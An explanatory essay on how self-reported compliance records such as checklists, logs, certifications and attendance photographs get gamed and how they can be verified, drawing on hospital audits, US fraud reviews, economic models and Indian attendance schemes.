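# Self-Reported Evidence of Compliance: How Photographs, Logs and Documents Are Gamed and How They Can Be Checked

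## What self-reported evidence is and what it is supposed to prove

At the University Hospital in Graz, Austria, a nurse ticks boxes on a form during each operation to show that the surgical team has made checks, including of the equipment and the site of the operation. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) reports that observers at 136 of these operations twice saw someone tick items although nobody on the team had answered. Anyone who read those forms later would have concluded that the team had done the checks.

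A form like this is a self-attestation, a statement or record of compliance that comes from the party whose compliance is in question. Other examples are a builder's photograph of a finished repair, a restaurant's log of fridge temperatures, a company's anti-bribery policy, and a ticked box on a government website. US agencies usually call it self-certification. Regulators, customers and the public constantly rely on such material, often without any other evidence.

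It helps to distinguish the claim, the record and the underlying act. The claim is what someone wants others to believe, here that the team confirmed the operation site. The record is the object they offer to support the claim, here the ticked form. The underlying act is what the rule requires, which in Graz means people in the room asking and answering questions. An inspector who picks up the form a month later has the claim and the record but can no longer observe the act.

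Some self-attestations come with no record at all. A person who ticks "I lost my work because of the pandemic" on a benefits form offers only the claim, which concerns a fact about their life rather than an act that a rule required. Most of the US government figures below concern this kind of self-attestation.

### From the act to the proof

Suppose a city requires a landlord to test every smoke alarm in a block of forty flats once a month and send in a log. The example and the ways it goes wrong are invented. For the log to prove compliance, six things must be true.

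1. The act happened. It did not if the caretaker stays in the office and writes "tested" forty times.
2. The record came from the act. Here the caretaker does test the alarms on Monday, but fills in the sheet on Friday by copying last month's, and an alarm that failed goes down as a pass.
3. Nobody changed the record afterwards. The caretaker writes "failed" beside flat 17, and a manager turns it into "passed" before the sheet goes to the city.
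4. The set of records is complete. The landlord sends eleven honest monthly sheets and leaves out March, when nine alarms failed.
5. The recorded act is the one the rule requires. The city wants a test with smoke. The caretaker presses the test button, which sounds the horn but may not show whether the alarm can detect smoke, and writes down exactly that.
6. The act served its purpose. The caretaker tests with smoke and truthfully records the same four dead alarms month after month, and nobody replaces them.

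All six links must hold, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each link has a 95% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chain has a chance of 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. Strengthening one link does little for the others. A digital seal that exposes later edits would reveal the manager's change to the entry for flat 17, but it would not show that the caretaker never left the office.

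Breaks can also make a compliant party look noncompliant. The Graz observers noted eight times that staff had carried out the checks due before anaesthesia but had not documented them, so a blank box doesn't by itself show that a check was skipped.

### A false record, the wrong thing, an empty act

The landlord's troubles come down to three different failures, and a remedy for one is often useless against another.

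A false record describes something that did not happen, or did not happen that way. The forty invented entries are the clearest case of fabrication, which means making a record of an act that never took place. The copied sheet and the manager's edit are also false records, but of tests that someone did carry out. An inspector could in principle expose each falsehood by comparing the log with another source of information about the same alarms.

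A record can be accurate and still not prove compliance, because it records the wrong thing. The button tests took place as written. So did the tests on the eleven sheets, but those sheets cover eleven months and the landlord's claim covers twelve. This was the most common failure in Graz. Of the observers' 79 written remarks over two years, 22 concerned a "time-out" that began too early, before some of the team had arrived. The time-out is a pause before the first incision in which the whole team confirms the essentials. A tick for such an early pause is accurate, since a pause did take place. Studying the form more closely would not reveal the problem, so the inspector has to compare what the form records with what the rule requires.

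A record can also be true even though people carried out the required steps without doing what the steps are for. During one Graz time-out, someone mentioned a mismatch over the operation site and the team did not stop, although catching a mismatch is much of the reason for holding a time-out. Organisational researchers call the wider pattern decoupling, in which a formal policy or record exists but practice does not follow it, or the policy does not bring the intended result.

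The lines between these categories are not always clear. Twice in Graz, the nurse coordinating the checklist both asked the question and answered it, which could count as an empty act or, if the tick means "the team answered", as a false record. Much depends on how the rule is worded. If the city's rule says only "test the alarms", pressing the button satisfies it, and the landlord has performed the required test as an empty act rather than recorded the wrong thing.

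### Why regulators accept it anyway

The US inspectors general, who work inside federal agencies but audit them independently of their management, have described these weaknesses in a one-page review. *Inspectors General Identify Self-Certification as a Major Fraud Risk* gathers findings from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 on contractors' taxes, home-energy rebates, pandemic unemployment benefits, rental assistance and broadband grants to tribes. According to the audits behind it and work by Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), agencies keep accepting unchecked claims mostly for reasons of cost, scale and access.

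Checking takes time and staff. According to GAO's *Nine Ways Congress Can Combat Fraud in the Federal Government* (2026), self-attestation has helped agencies get money out quickly because they don't verify what applicants tell them. The Treasury runs a service called Do Not Pay that lets agencies check a recipient against several databases before paying. Only 4% of federal programmes use it fully, and others cited limited resources and privacy concerns as reasons for not doing so.

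Scale mattered most in the pandemic, when new unemployment claims of all kinds rose to ten times their usual level within two or three weeks. In March 2020 Congress created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others whom ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) reports that, according to officials, setting up a new benefit programme normally takes 30 to 48 months. States had no earnings data for people outside the insurance system, so they had little to check claims against. The statute also provided for self-certification, which the Labor Department said it could not change on its own.

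In other cases, the government holds records that could verify a claim, but the official in charge is not allowed to see them. Companies seeking federal contracts must state in an online register whether they have overdue federal taxes. Only the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could confirm the answer for contracting officers, and tax-secrecy law forbids it to do so. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which can see IRS records, compared them with the register for 71 contractors in *Reliance on Self-Certifications Resulted in Federal Agencies Awarding Contracts and Grants* (2022). Of these, 66 had certified either that they had no overdue taxes or that they had not yet been notified of any, although IRS records showed a debt above the permitted threshold.

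That is 93%, but the auditors picked the 71 by judgment, not at random, so the figure can't be generalized to all contractors. Of the more than 83,000 recipients of contracts and grants in the period, 3,978 (under 5%) owed overdue tax. A mismatch also doesn't prove that a contractor lied, and TIGTA itself wrote of "potentially inaccurate" certifications. Congress had already given the IRS $30 million to build a system through which companies could request a tax certificate, so the evidence would come from the office that holds the tax records. The IRS was still working on the system at the time of the audit.

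### What the headline figures cover

The inspectors general's review reports fraud indicators in 10.8% of pandemic unemployment claims and $16.9 billion in potential fraud. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General and its contractor, the accounting firm Key & Associates, got these figures by running data checks on over 12 million claims that states had handed over, filed between April 2020 and September 2021.

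| What the check flagged | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Suspicious email address | 6.2% |
| Social Security number used in several states | 6.1% |
| Social Security number of a dead person | 0.3% |
| Any of the three | 10.8% |

The rows add up to more than the total because some claims raised more than one flag. No state agency had investigated the flagged claims, so 10.8% is not a fraud rate. As an estimate of fraud, it may be too high because some flags will have innocent explanations, or too low because these checks mostly detect stolen or reused identities. They would miss a claimant who gave a real name but lied about having lost work, a lie that self-certification left unchecked. By March 2023 the states had established about $1.9 billion in fraud, including the weekly federal supplement paid with the benefit. The true amount could be far from either figure.

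The auditors also ran the checks on a sister programme that required documents about employment, and the checks flagged only 0.8% of its claims. The documents probably do not explain the whole difference, because the sister programme extended benefits for people whom the states already knew from ordinary unemployment insurance, while the new programme accepted people the states did not know, during a surge in claims. Congress began requiring documents for the new programme in late December 2020, after claimants had already filed 81% of the claims that states would approve.

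But the auditors also concluded that people outside the ordinary system received the help Congress intended, and the Labor Department credits the programme with keeping 5 million Americans out of poverty. How much fraud to accept in exchange for that speed is partly a political question. GAO wants Congress to end self-attestation of identity and eligibility altogether. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Using “Lessons Learned” From the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2024) proposes a milder approach for a $4.3 billion rebate scheme. Applicants could state their income, but it would be validated before payment, for instance by requiring them to allow access to their tax records.

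### The safety promises of AI companies

Companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to test them for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as those abilities grow. Sixteen companies made such commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks the company tests for and which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

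Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR surveyed, for example, had a threshold for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. Eight frameworks included conditions under which the company would halt development.

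A framework is a company's promise about future conduct, so it doesn't show whether the company has run the tests, guarded the model's files or held back a release when the safeguards weren't ready. Evidence of those acts comes in later documents, which the company also writes, and all three failures can occur in them. For example, a developer might run a weak test that doesn't draw out what the model can do, then accurately report a score that understates the model's capabilities. Seven of the twelve frameworks addressed this risk by stating an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

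California has made part of this a legal duty. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. According to the National Law Review, it must also publish transparency reports and send regular assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen lists those audits among the provisions that SB 53 left out. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new law "very light-touch" and described transparency as its means of ensuring safety. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praised it for leaving developers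 flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

Regulators rely on the companies' own word here because they lack access, much like the contracting officers who could not see tax files. The tests run on the company's own computers, often on models that nobody outside the company can use yet, and SB 53 does not require the company to let an independent auditor in. Scale is not the obstacle, because a regulator overseeing a dozen developers, unlike one handling 12 million benefit claims, has few enough cases to examine each closely.

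## When a record counts as evidence: the cost of faking and the chance of being checked

A city official who reads a landlord's smoke-alarm log has to judge how likely it is that somebody tested the alarms. That depends on what the official believed beforehand and on how much more likely landlords who did the tests are to submit such a log than landlords who didn't.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

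odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving the record if someone did the act, divided by the probability of receiving it if nobody did. Suppose 60% of landlords do the monthly tests, so the odds before seeing a log are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Suppose also that 95% of those who test send in a log (the rest forget), and 5% of those who don't test send in an invented one. The likelihood ratio is then 95/5 = 19. For a landlord who sends in a log, the new odds are 1.5 × 19 = 28.5, so the probability that they did the tests is 28.5/29.5, or about 97%.

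Now suppose that 90% of the landlords who skip the tests send in an invented log. The ratio drops to 95/90, or about 1.06, and the probability is about 61%, so the official learns almost nothing from an identical log.

| Share of non-testers who send a log | Likelihood ratio | Chance of tests if a log arrives | Chance of tests if no log arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 97% | 7% |
| 20% | 4.75 | 88% | 9% |
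| 50% | 1.9 | 74% | 13% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 61% | 43% |

In the bottom row, a missing log lowers the official's estimate by 17 percentage points, while a log raises it by only one. If the ratio were exactly 1, the log would be what Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a neutral signal, one that leaves every belief unchanged.

The value of a record depends on how hard it is to produce without complying. Detail helps only if it is harder to invent than to record honestly. Forty lines of times and initials may be no better than a single tick, because a caretaker can make them up in ten minutes. Officials rarely know whether they live in the 5% city or the 90% city, but they can often work out how hard a record is to fake and what happens to people who get caught.

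### When faking pays

Say the tests cost the landlord $50 a month more than inventing the log. Call the chance that the city detects a false log *d* and the penalty *s*. For a landlord who cares only about average cost, faking pays when

$50 > *d* × *s*

With a 5% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $50/0.05 = $1,000 to make faking unprofitable on average. Even a $500 fine, ten times the cost of the $50 job, costs the faker an average of only $25 a month and leaves a profit of $25.

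*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) applies the same condition to harmful acts in general, building on Gary Becker's 1968 work. Becker noticed that deterrence depends only on the product of the fine and the chance of detection, while checks cost money and fines cost society little. An authority could therefore save money by raising the fine to $10,000 and cutting the chance of detection to 0.5%. This works only if the offender can pay the fine. A landlord with $3,000 to lose treats a $10,000 fine as a $3,000 one, so at a 0.5% chance of detection the expected fine is $15 rather than $50.

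The chance of detection, *d*, is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that the inspector recognises a false log. If the city visits one landlord in ten and inspectors recognise half of the false logs, *d* is 5%. The city can raise *d* with more visits or better inspectors. It can also send a second inspector to repeat some of the first one's work, which is called a backcheck. Researchers arranged backchecks for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

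The cost of making a fake reduces what the landlord gains from it. If a convincing fake costs $30, the landlord saves only $20 by faking, and a penalty above $400 is enough to deter it. When that cost falls towards zero, as it has for photographs now that AI can edit them, the penalty needed rises back towards $1,000, and a penalty just above $400 no longer deters faking.

Deterrence also makes the logs that nobody checks stronger evidence. Landlords differ in what the tests cost them, so a $1,000 penalty stops a landlord who would save $40 by faking the log but not one who would save $80. Each rise in the expected penalty deters some of the remaining fakers, which raises the likelihood ratio of every log that still comes in.

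### What a random sample catches

Inspectors usually check a sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, a record picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 10% false and 20 checked, that is about 88%. With 1% false and 20 checked, it is about 18%. To have a 95% chance of catching one, the inspector needs 29 records in the first case and 299 in the second. (A handy approximation is 3 divided by *p*.)

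The formula holds only if the inspector picks records at random from a large set and recognises every false one on sight. If the inspector recognises only half of them, the 88% falls to 64%.

Random sampling takes no account of how much each false record matters. A block of forty flats with monthly alarm tests produces 480 log entries a year. If the caretaker skipped one test and wrote "passed", a sample of 20 entries has about a 4% chance of including it. The skipped test may have been on the only dead alarm in the building. To catch rare, serious omissions, an inspector has to identify the items where an omission would be worst and check all of them. Even checking every submitted sheet won't reveal a false entry on a sheet the landlord never sent.

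### Which claims to check

Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, divides the field into two approaches. Under costly state verification, the insurer can pay to learn the truth. Under costly state falsification, the policyholder spends resources on building up a claim so that the insurer won't detect the fraud.

The first approach goes back to Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In the model, a firm takes an investor's money and earns an income that depends on luck and only the firm can see. An audit would show the investor the true figure but use up resources. Before the income arrives, the two sides agree on what the firm will pay and under what circumstances there will be an audit.

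Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the firm's income, because the firm would report whatever income made the payment lowest. So the firm owes a fixed sum, and the only way to pay less is to submit to an audit. Suppose it owes $100,000. Firms that earned $150,000 and $400,000 both pay that amount, gain nothing by lying, and don't need to be audited. A firm that reports $60,000 gets an audit. Townsend offered this as an explanation of why so much lending is plain debt, and why insurance policies have deductibles, which spare the insurer from investigating small losses.

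Checks should target the claims that reduce what the claimant owes. A borrower may owe less after reporting bad news, but a landlord avoids a fine by reporting good news, such as "all forty alarms passed". An inspector with limited time should therefore spend it on the logs that show no failures.

Townsend then showed, in an example with two possible incomes, that the investor can save money by auditing low reports at random instead of every time, and that both sides do better as a result. A firm that hid a high income would lose so much if audited that the risk of an audit is enough to keep it honest. Townsend called this "a major criticism" of the fixed rule.

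The most important assumption in Townsend's model is that an audit reveals the truth without error. An audit that consists of reading papers the firm prepared does not meet this assumption. Even when an audit could find the truth, the party being audited can make it harder to find. *Hardball and the soft touch* studies policyholders who spend money to raise the insurer's cost of verification. The best insurance contract then deliberately overpays for losses that are easy to monitor, to make evasion less attractive.

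Townsend's investor also sticks to the agreed plan. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* drops that assumption for an insurer, and the policyholder no longer always tells the truth. If the threat of audits made everyone honest, each audit would be a waste of money once the claims were in, so the insurer would stop auditing and policyholders could profit from lying again. A city makes the same mistake when it cuts its inspection budget because the logs look clean.

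### Tests that allow for faking

*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) starts from the cost of faking. Two people again share a risk, and everyone can see the outcome, but the person whose income is at risk can falsify it at a cost. The best contract that gives that person no reason to falsify is flat over low outcomes, then rises by less than one dollar for each extra dollar of outcome.

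A contract like this limits how much someone can gain by lying. Suppose a convincing false entry cost a landlord $3 to make. Faking would not be worthwhile if the city paid $2 for each alarm recorded as tested, but it would be at $10. Lowering the stakes attached to a record can therefore protect it as well as a new inspection would, although it also weakens the incentive to do the tests. Lacker and Weinberg also found that the best contract overall may tolerate some falsification. This approach works only if faking costs something and the people writing the contract know roughly how much.

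In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out how to design a pass-or-fail test when the party being tested can secretly falsify its inputs. Their main example is car emissions, where manufacturers have used "defeat devices", software that makes a car run cleaner during a test. The regulator chooses and announces the test, the manufacturer decides how much to falsify, and the regulator approves or rejects the car.

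In an invented example, the legal limit is 100 units of emissions, approval is worth $1 million to the manufacturer, and making a car look one unit cleaner costs $50,000. A manufacturer will then fake up to 20 units to get approval. If the pass mark is the legal limit, every car that emits up to 120 units passes. If the regulator sets the pass mark at 80 instead, the manufacturer of a car that emits 100 can just afford to fake the difference, but for a car that emits 101 this would cost $1.05 million, more than approval is worth. Every legal car then passes and no illegal one does, but the manufacturer of a legal car that emits 90 also has to cheat, at a cost of $500,000. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test has to induce it.

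The scheme fails when faking is cheaper. If faking costs $5,000 a unit, the manufacturer of a car that emits 150 can fake a reading of zero for $750,000, and no pass mark is stricter than zero. The regulator's best remaining option is to approve some illegal cars on purpose. If the car at 150 has a 25% chance of approval when it shows its true figure, honesty is worth $250,000 to the manufacturer. Faking would bring the same amount after its cost, so the manufacturer has no reason to cheat. When faking is cheaper still, the regulator must also reject some legal cars. When faking is free, the likelihood ratio is again 1, so the regulator learns nothing from the test and has to approve or reject every car on prior belief alone. The regulator can then learn only from technology that detects the falsification itself, and such technology adds most when faking is cheap.

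The crucial assumption here is that bigger lies take more effort or money. That is plausible for engines but much less so for paperwork, where writing "passed" beside a dead alarm is as easy as writing it beside a weak one. If every fake is equally easy, a stricter pass mark can't separate the worst offender from the marginal one, because either both can fake a pass or neither can. The regulator also has to know how easily people can fake. Perez-Richet and Skreta contrast their model with work by Frankel and Kartik and by Ball, in which people differ in their skill at gaming and that skill is private information. A high score then partly measures that skill, so it is less informative about the quality being tested.

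Testing harder isn't always possible either. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who keeps a candidate on probation and chooses at each moment how to test them, while a bad candidate can spend resources to imitate a good one. The need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test. An employer who can't commit to future tests either decides correctly after a costly delay or decides immediately and may be wrong.

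### Getting people to admit it

So far we have considered records that people submit to show compliance. Kaplow and Shavell instead model an authority that invites people to report their own violations. Each person decides whether to commit a harmful act. The authority examines people at random and fines anyone it catches, but those who admit the act pay a smaller sum and are not examined. Violators accept this offer if the sum is no more than the fine they would otherwise expect, which is the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

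If the fine for skipping the tests is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 5%, the city should charge landlords $50 when they admit to skipping them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 landlords skip the tests and each examination costs $400. Without the offer of a reduced fine, the city examines 50 landlords and spends $20,000. With the offer, the 200 admit what they did and the city examines 5% of the other 800, which costs $16,000. Skipping the tests still costs a landlord $50 on average, so the same people skip them, but the city spends a fifth less on examinations. Those who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a certain $50 instead of facing a 5% chance of a $1,000 fine.

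The saving depends on the city continuing to examine landlords who say they did nothing wrong. When Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to acts of differing severity, the chance of examination is highest for people who deny wrongdoing and falls to zero for those who admit the worst acts. If examinations sometimes condemn innocent people, everyone they condemn is innocent, because all the guilty have already confessed.

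Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why real violators often keep quiet. The discount for admitting a violation may be too small, people may underestimate the risk of being caught or not know they broke a rule, and some know they are harder to catch than most. This last group is the hardest to persuade, because a reduced penalty set for the average violator is still higher than the penalty they can expect if they keep quiet. The model also doesn't carry over directly to most self-attestations. An admission is believable because it exposes the person who makes it to a penalty, whereas a claim of compliance usually benefits the person who makes it, whether or not it is true. Reports of safety incidents, which California now requires from large AI developers, are closer to admissions.

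### When silence is bad news

A regulator can sometimes learn from a missing record, through a process economists call unraveling. For example, five landlords have true pass rates of 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Each can prove the figure at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. If all five stay silent, the city assumes the average, 80%. The landlords at 100% and 90% therefore prove their figures. The silent group now averages 70%, so the landlord at 80% does the same. That lowers the average to 65%, which gives the landlord at 70% a reason to follow. Only the 60% landlord is still silent, and the city correctly infers that landlord's pass rate.

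Milgrom proves the general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything relevant. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

This process works only if proof is free, reports can't be false, and the buyer can tell that something is missing. Suppose that proving a pass rate costs a landlord the equivalent of 18 points of reputation. The landlord at 100% still does it. The other four average 75%, so the one at 90% would gain only 15 points and stays silent along with the bad landlords. Risk can also discourage disclosure. A company may withhold a description of its security because burglars would read it too, or an incident report because it would invite a lawsuit, so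 a regulator who assumes the worst about that silence may be wrong.

Silence is also hard to interpret when the other side may have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a listener who knows neither the facts nor whether the speaker knows them, and finds that full truth-telling is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose we add five landlords who never measured their pass rates and who also average 80%. The landlords at 70% and 60% can now stay silent and pass as landlords who never measured. The silent group of seven averages about 76%, which is higher than either landlord's actual rate.

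Milgrom also looks at a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer, who expects this, concludes only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A regulator with only an afternoon to read a thousand pages is in much the same position.

A missing record is easier to interpret when a rule fixes in advance which records must exist. If the landlord must keep a sheet for each month and March is missing, the city can ask for it, and can suspect that the landlord is hiding something if the sheet never arrives. But if the landlord sends a dozen photographs of working alarms, the city can't tell how many others the caretaker took.

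## Photographs: from tamper-proof cameras to AI-edited proof

When cameras used film, a photograph was harder to fake than a tick on a form. In September 2003, Seva Mandir, a charity in the Indian state of Rajasthan, began paying some of its teachers according to the attendance shown in photographs their pupils took. Researchers also visited the schools unannounced to check how well the photographs matched the teachers' actual attendance.

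### A camera in the classroom

The charity Seva Mandir ran about 150 village schools, each with one teacher and about 20 pupils. When the teacher was absent, the school closed. In August 2003 researchers found 44% of teachers absent, although Seva Mandir scolded frequent absentees and threatened to dismiss them.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes a trial in which the charity Seva Mandir assigned cameras to a random half of 120 schools. Seven schools closed before the programme was announced, which left 57 with cameras and 56 without. In the camera schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the other children at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time on each picture. Heavy tape covered the buttons that set the clock, and a seal would have shown any tampering, but none occurred.

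A day was valid if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. Seva Mandir collected the film every two months and calculated the teachers' pay from it, in rupees:

monthly pay = 500 + 50 × max(0, days worked − 10)

Holidays and training days, about three a month, counted as days worked. A teacher could therefore earn between 500 and about 1,300 rupees a month (roughly $11.50 to $29.50 at the time). Teachers in the other schools got a flat 1,000 rupees.

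The researchers didn't use the photographs to judge whether the programme worked. A separate team visited every school once a month without warning, and the teachers knew that Seva Mandir would not see its findings. Over 30 months the team found 21% of teachers absent in the camera schools and 42% in the others, a difference of 21 percentage points. (An earlier version of the study, Duflo and Hanna (2005), in *Monitoring Works*, put the first figure at 22%.)

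The extra days were real school days, since visitors who found a school open were as likely to see the teacher teaching in the camera schools as in the others. After a year, test scores in the camera schools were 0.17 standard deviations higher, roughly enough to move an average pupil past 7% of their peers. By February 2006, 26% of pupils in the camera schools had moved up to government schools, compared with 16% in the other schools.

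For 1,337 school days, the researchers had both photographs and a visit. The two agreed on 80% of these days. On 13%, visitors found the school open but the photographs didn't count as a valid day, often because they were taken less than the required five hours apart. Teachers complained that someone who stayed for four hours and 55 minutes got no credit.

On the remaining 88 days (7%), the photographs were valid but the visitors found the school closed. On 54 of those days, the teacher had been there in the morning, left, and come back for the second picture. The rest came from visits after closing time or missing data on times. Duflo and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly didn't game the system.

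The 7% looks more worrying as a share of only the closed schools. If visitors found about 21% of these schools closed, as they did over the whole experiment, then about 280 were closed, and nearly a third of those had valid photographs for the day. Two photographs can show that a teacher was present at two moments, but not what happened in the hours between.

### Was it the camera or the money?

Seva Mandir introduced the camera and the new pay together, so the experiment can't directly separate their effects. The researchers instead used a quirk of the pay formula. A teacher who has worked only five days, with five working days left in the month, can reach at most ten, which pays the same 500 rupees as staying at home. The camera would still record each absence, but the teacher has no financial reason to come in until the count restarts on the first day of the next month.

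When the month changed, attendance jumped among teachers who had been unable to earn the bonus, but not among those who had already been earning it. If teachers had been responding only to the camera, the change of month should have made no difference.

Duflo and colleagues also modeled how a teacher decides each day whether to go to work. They fitted the model to data from the camera schools and then set the bonus to zero. Their preferred version predicted 12.9 days of work a month, the same as in the comparison schools, while teachers with cameras worked about 17. The bonus alone could therefore account for the whole difference.

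I would be wrong to treat this as settled by the model alone, since simpler versions fitted badly (one predicted 1.3 days a month).

 

Seva Mandir also dismissed nobody during the experiment, so cameras backed by a real threat of dismissal might have had an effect of their own. The charity needed the cameras to run the pay scheme, because it inspected too rarely to count the days each teacher worked.

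### The same idea for millions of workers

India's employment scheme, MGNREGS, guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year. IndiaSpend's *Flawed MGNREGS Attendance App Impacts Workers’ Pay* reports 142 million active workers. Worksite supervisors, called mates, used to mark attendance on paper rolls. In 2021 the Ministry of Rural Development introduced an attendance app, the National Mobile Monitoring System (NMMS), and made it compulsory for nearly all projects from January 2023.

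The mate had to photograph the workers twice a day, and the app stamped each picture with the time and location. According to Odisha Diary's *Change in Geo Tagged Rules*, the phone had to be within 10 metres of the worksite's recorded position, and the two pictures had to be taken at least four hours apart. As written, these rules were at least as strict as Seva Mandir's.

On 8 July 2025 the ministry told the states that people were misusing or manipulating the app in seven ways. Down To Earth's *Rural ministry backtracks on digital-first attendance system for MGNREGS workers* lists them:

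| What the ministry found | What a checker needs to notice it |
|---|---|
| Pictures unrelated to the work | The picture |
| Old pictures instead of live ones | The picture, if glare or the edge of a screen shows; otherwise the original |
| A different number of people from the roll | The picture and the roll |
| A different mix of men and women from the roll | The picture and the roll |
| The same picture on several rolls | The other rolls |
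| Different people in the morning and afternoon | Both pictures |
| No afternoon picture | The list of uploads |

People often submitted old pictures by pointing the phone at an existing photograph. A member of the research group LibTech India wrote in an opinion article in The Wire that the app would accept a photograph of a tree or a blank wall.

An official could have noticed nearly all of this from a desk, which suggests that hardly anyone was checking the photographs. The list also leaves out anything a desk check would miss. For example, workers could pose in the morning, go home and come back to pose again, and both photographs would look valid, as they did for the teachers who left in the middle of the day.

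The ministry ordered village councils to verify every photograph. Officials at the next three levels up had to recheck 20%, 10% and 5%. If those three samples are random and independent, the chance that none of them includes a given false photograph is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 68%. For a mate who uploads one false photograph a day for 20 working days, the chance that none is rechecked is about 1 in 2,000.

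That calculation assumes officials look carefully, recognise a fake and report it. The ministry told states to use existing staff, and the village councils were checking pictures that their own workers had taken. Civil society groups quoted in The Telegraph India's *Government admits NREGA attendance misuse, orders manual photo verification* called the full check "not feasible".

### Honest workers and failed uploads

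Under the same circular, a worker with only one photograph would get half a day's pay, and a worker with none would get nothing. MGNREGS had traditionally paid for the amount of work completed. Now someone could finish the work and still lose the wage because the mate's phone had no signal.

NREGA Sangharsh Morcha, a workers' group, called this "administrative cruelty" (Counterview, 2025). Workers could look up their photographs online for 15 days, but according to The Wire most had too little access to smartphones to do so. The article also says that officials in the Nallamala forest stopped offering work altogether because they feared being held responsible for wages lost to the app's faults. In exceptional cases, a district official could enter attendance by hand.

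Seva Mandir gave teachers 48 hours to report a broken camera to a hotline. Someone then brought a replacement, and the teacher got credit for the missing day.

### Why it worked in one place and not the other

The biggest difference was probably how much work a fake took. To get a valid day without teaching, a Seva Mandir teacher had to gather eight children at the school twice, at least five hours apart, which was already much of the work of opening the school. None of the 88 suspicious days clearly involved a teacher who had stayed away all day. A mate needed only an old photograph, so a pair of worksite photographs had a much lower likelihood ratio, even though the rules looked similar.

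Seva Mandir also controlled the device, a sealed, single-purpose camera, while mates ran the app on ordinary phones. The app refused to record a new day's attendance if the previous afternoon's picture was missing, but mates found they could get around this by uninstalling and reinstalling it.

The number of pictures was also a problem. The 57 camera schools produced roughly 2,000 a month, which Seva Mandir had to review to work out the pay. The scheme that replaced MGNREGS recorded about 460 million days of work in less than four months of 2026, or about 4 million a day. Checking on that scale requires a large staff or a computer.

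At Seva Mandir, teachers controlled the cameras and their own pay depended on the photographs, so they had every reason to take both pictures properly. On an Indian worksite, the mate holds the phone, but the worker loses the wage if the mate makes a mistake.

Finally, the researchers' monthly visits measured attendance without relying on the pictures. The app had no comparable check, so nobody can say with confidence whether it let through more false attendance than the paper rolls had. The ministry's letter shows that the abuse was serious enough to change the rules, but it lists the abuses without giving their frequency.

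### Face checks and cloned apps

India has since replaced much of the technology and, on 1 July 2026, the scheme itself. The new programme, VB-G RAM G, guarantees 125 days of work a year, according to the Press Information Bureau. The ministry had already introduced face authentication in March. The mate now photographs each worker individually instead of as a group, and software compares the face with the registered worker's, as Amar Ujala's *फर्जी हाजिरी लगाई तो पकड़ेगा एआई* (2026) explains.

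This made it harder to put one person's face on another's record, but it could also turn honest people away. ETV Bharat (2026) describes workers whom the app failed to recognise because of a beard, a shaved head, poor light or a face changed by fever. Mates asked women to take out their nose studs. One widow said the app would not register her because her eyes had been small since birth.

Meanwhile, people were selling copies of the app that skipped the live camera. Officials in Kashmir filed a police complaint about such clones in August 2025, according to Rising Kashmir's *RDD warns against fake MGNREGA Apps, registers FIR*. A year later, Rediff's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Jaisalmer* reported about 256,000 cases of duplicate photographs in Rajasthan's face checks, 205,000 of them in a single district. Officials there allege that a third-party app exploited a flaw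 in the official one.

In Uttar Pradesh, a clone could reportedly mark a whole group present from pictures stored on the phone. According to Pandey, a reporter for the newspaper Dainik Jagran, sellers charged 15,000 to 20,000 rupees for an access key and 1,000 rupees to mark 100 workers present. The clone needed a village employment assistant's login, and a senior local official's login to activate the device. A district official replied that the clone could record attendance only once a day, so the requirement for two entries would stop it.

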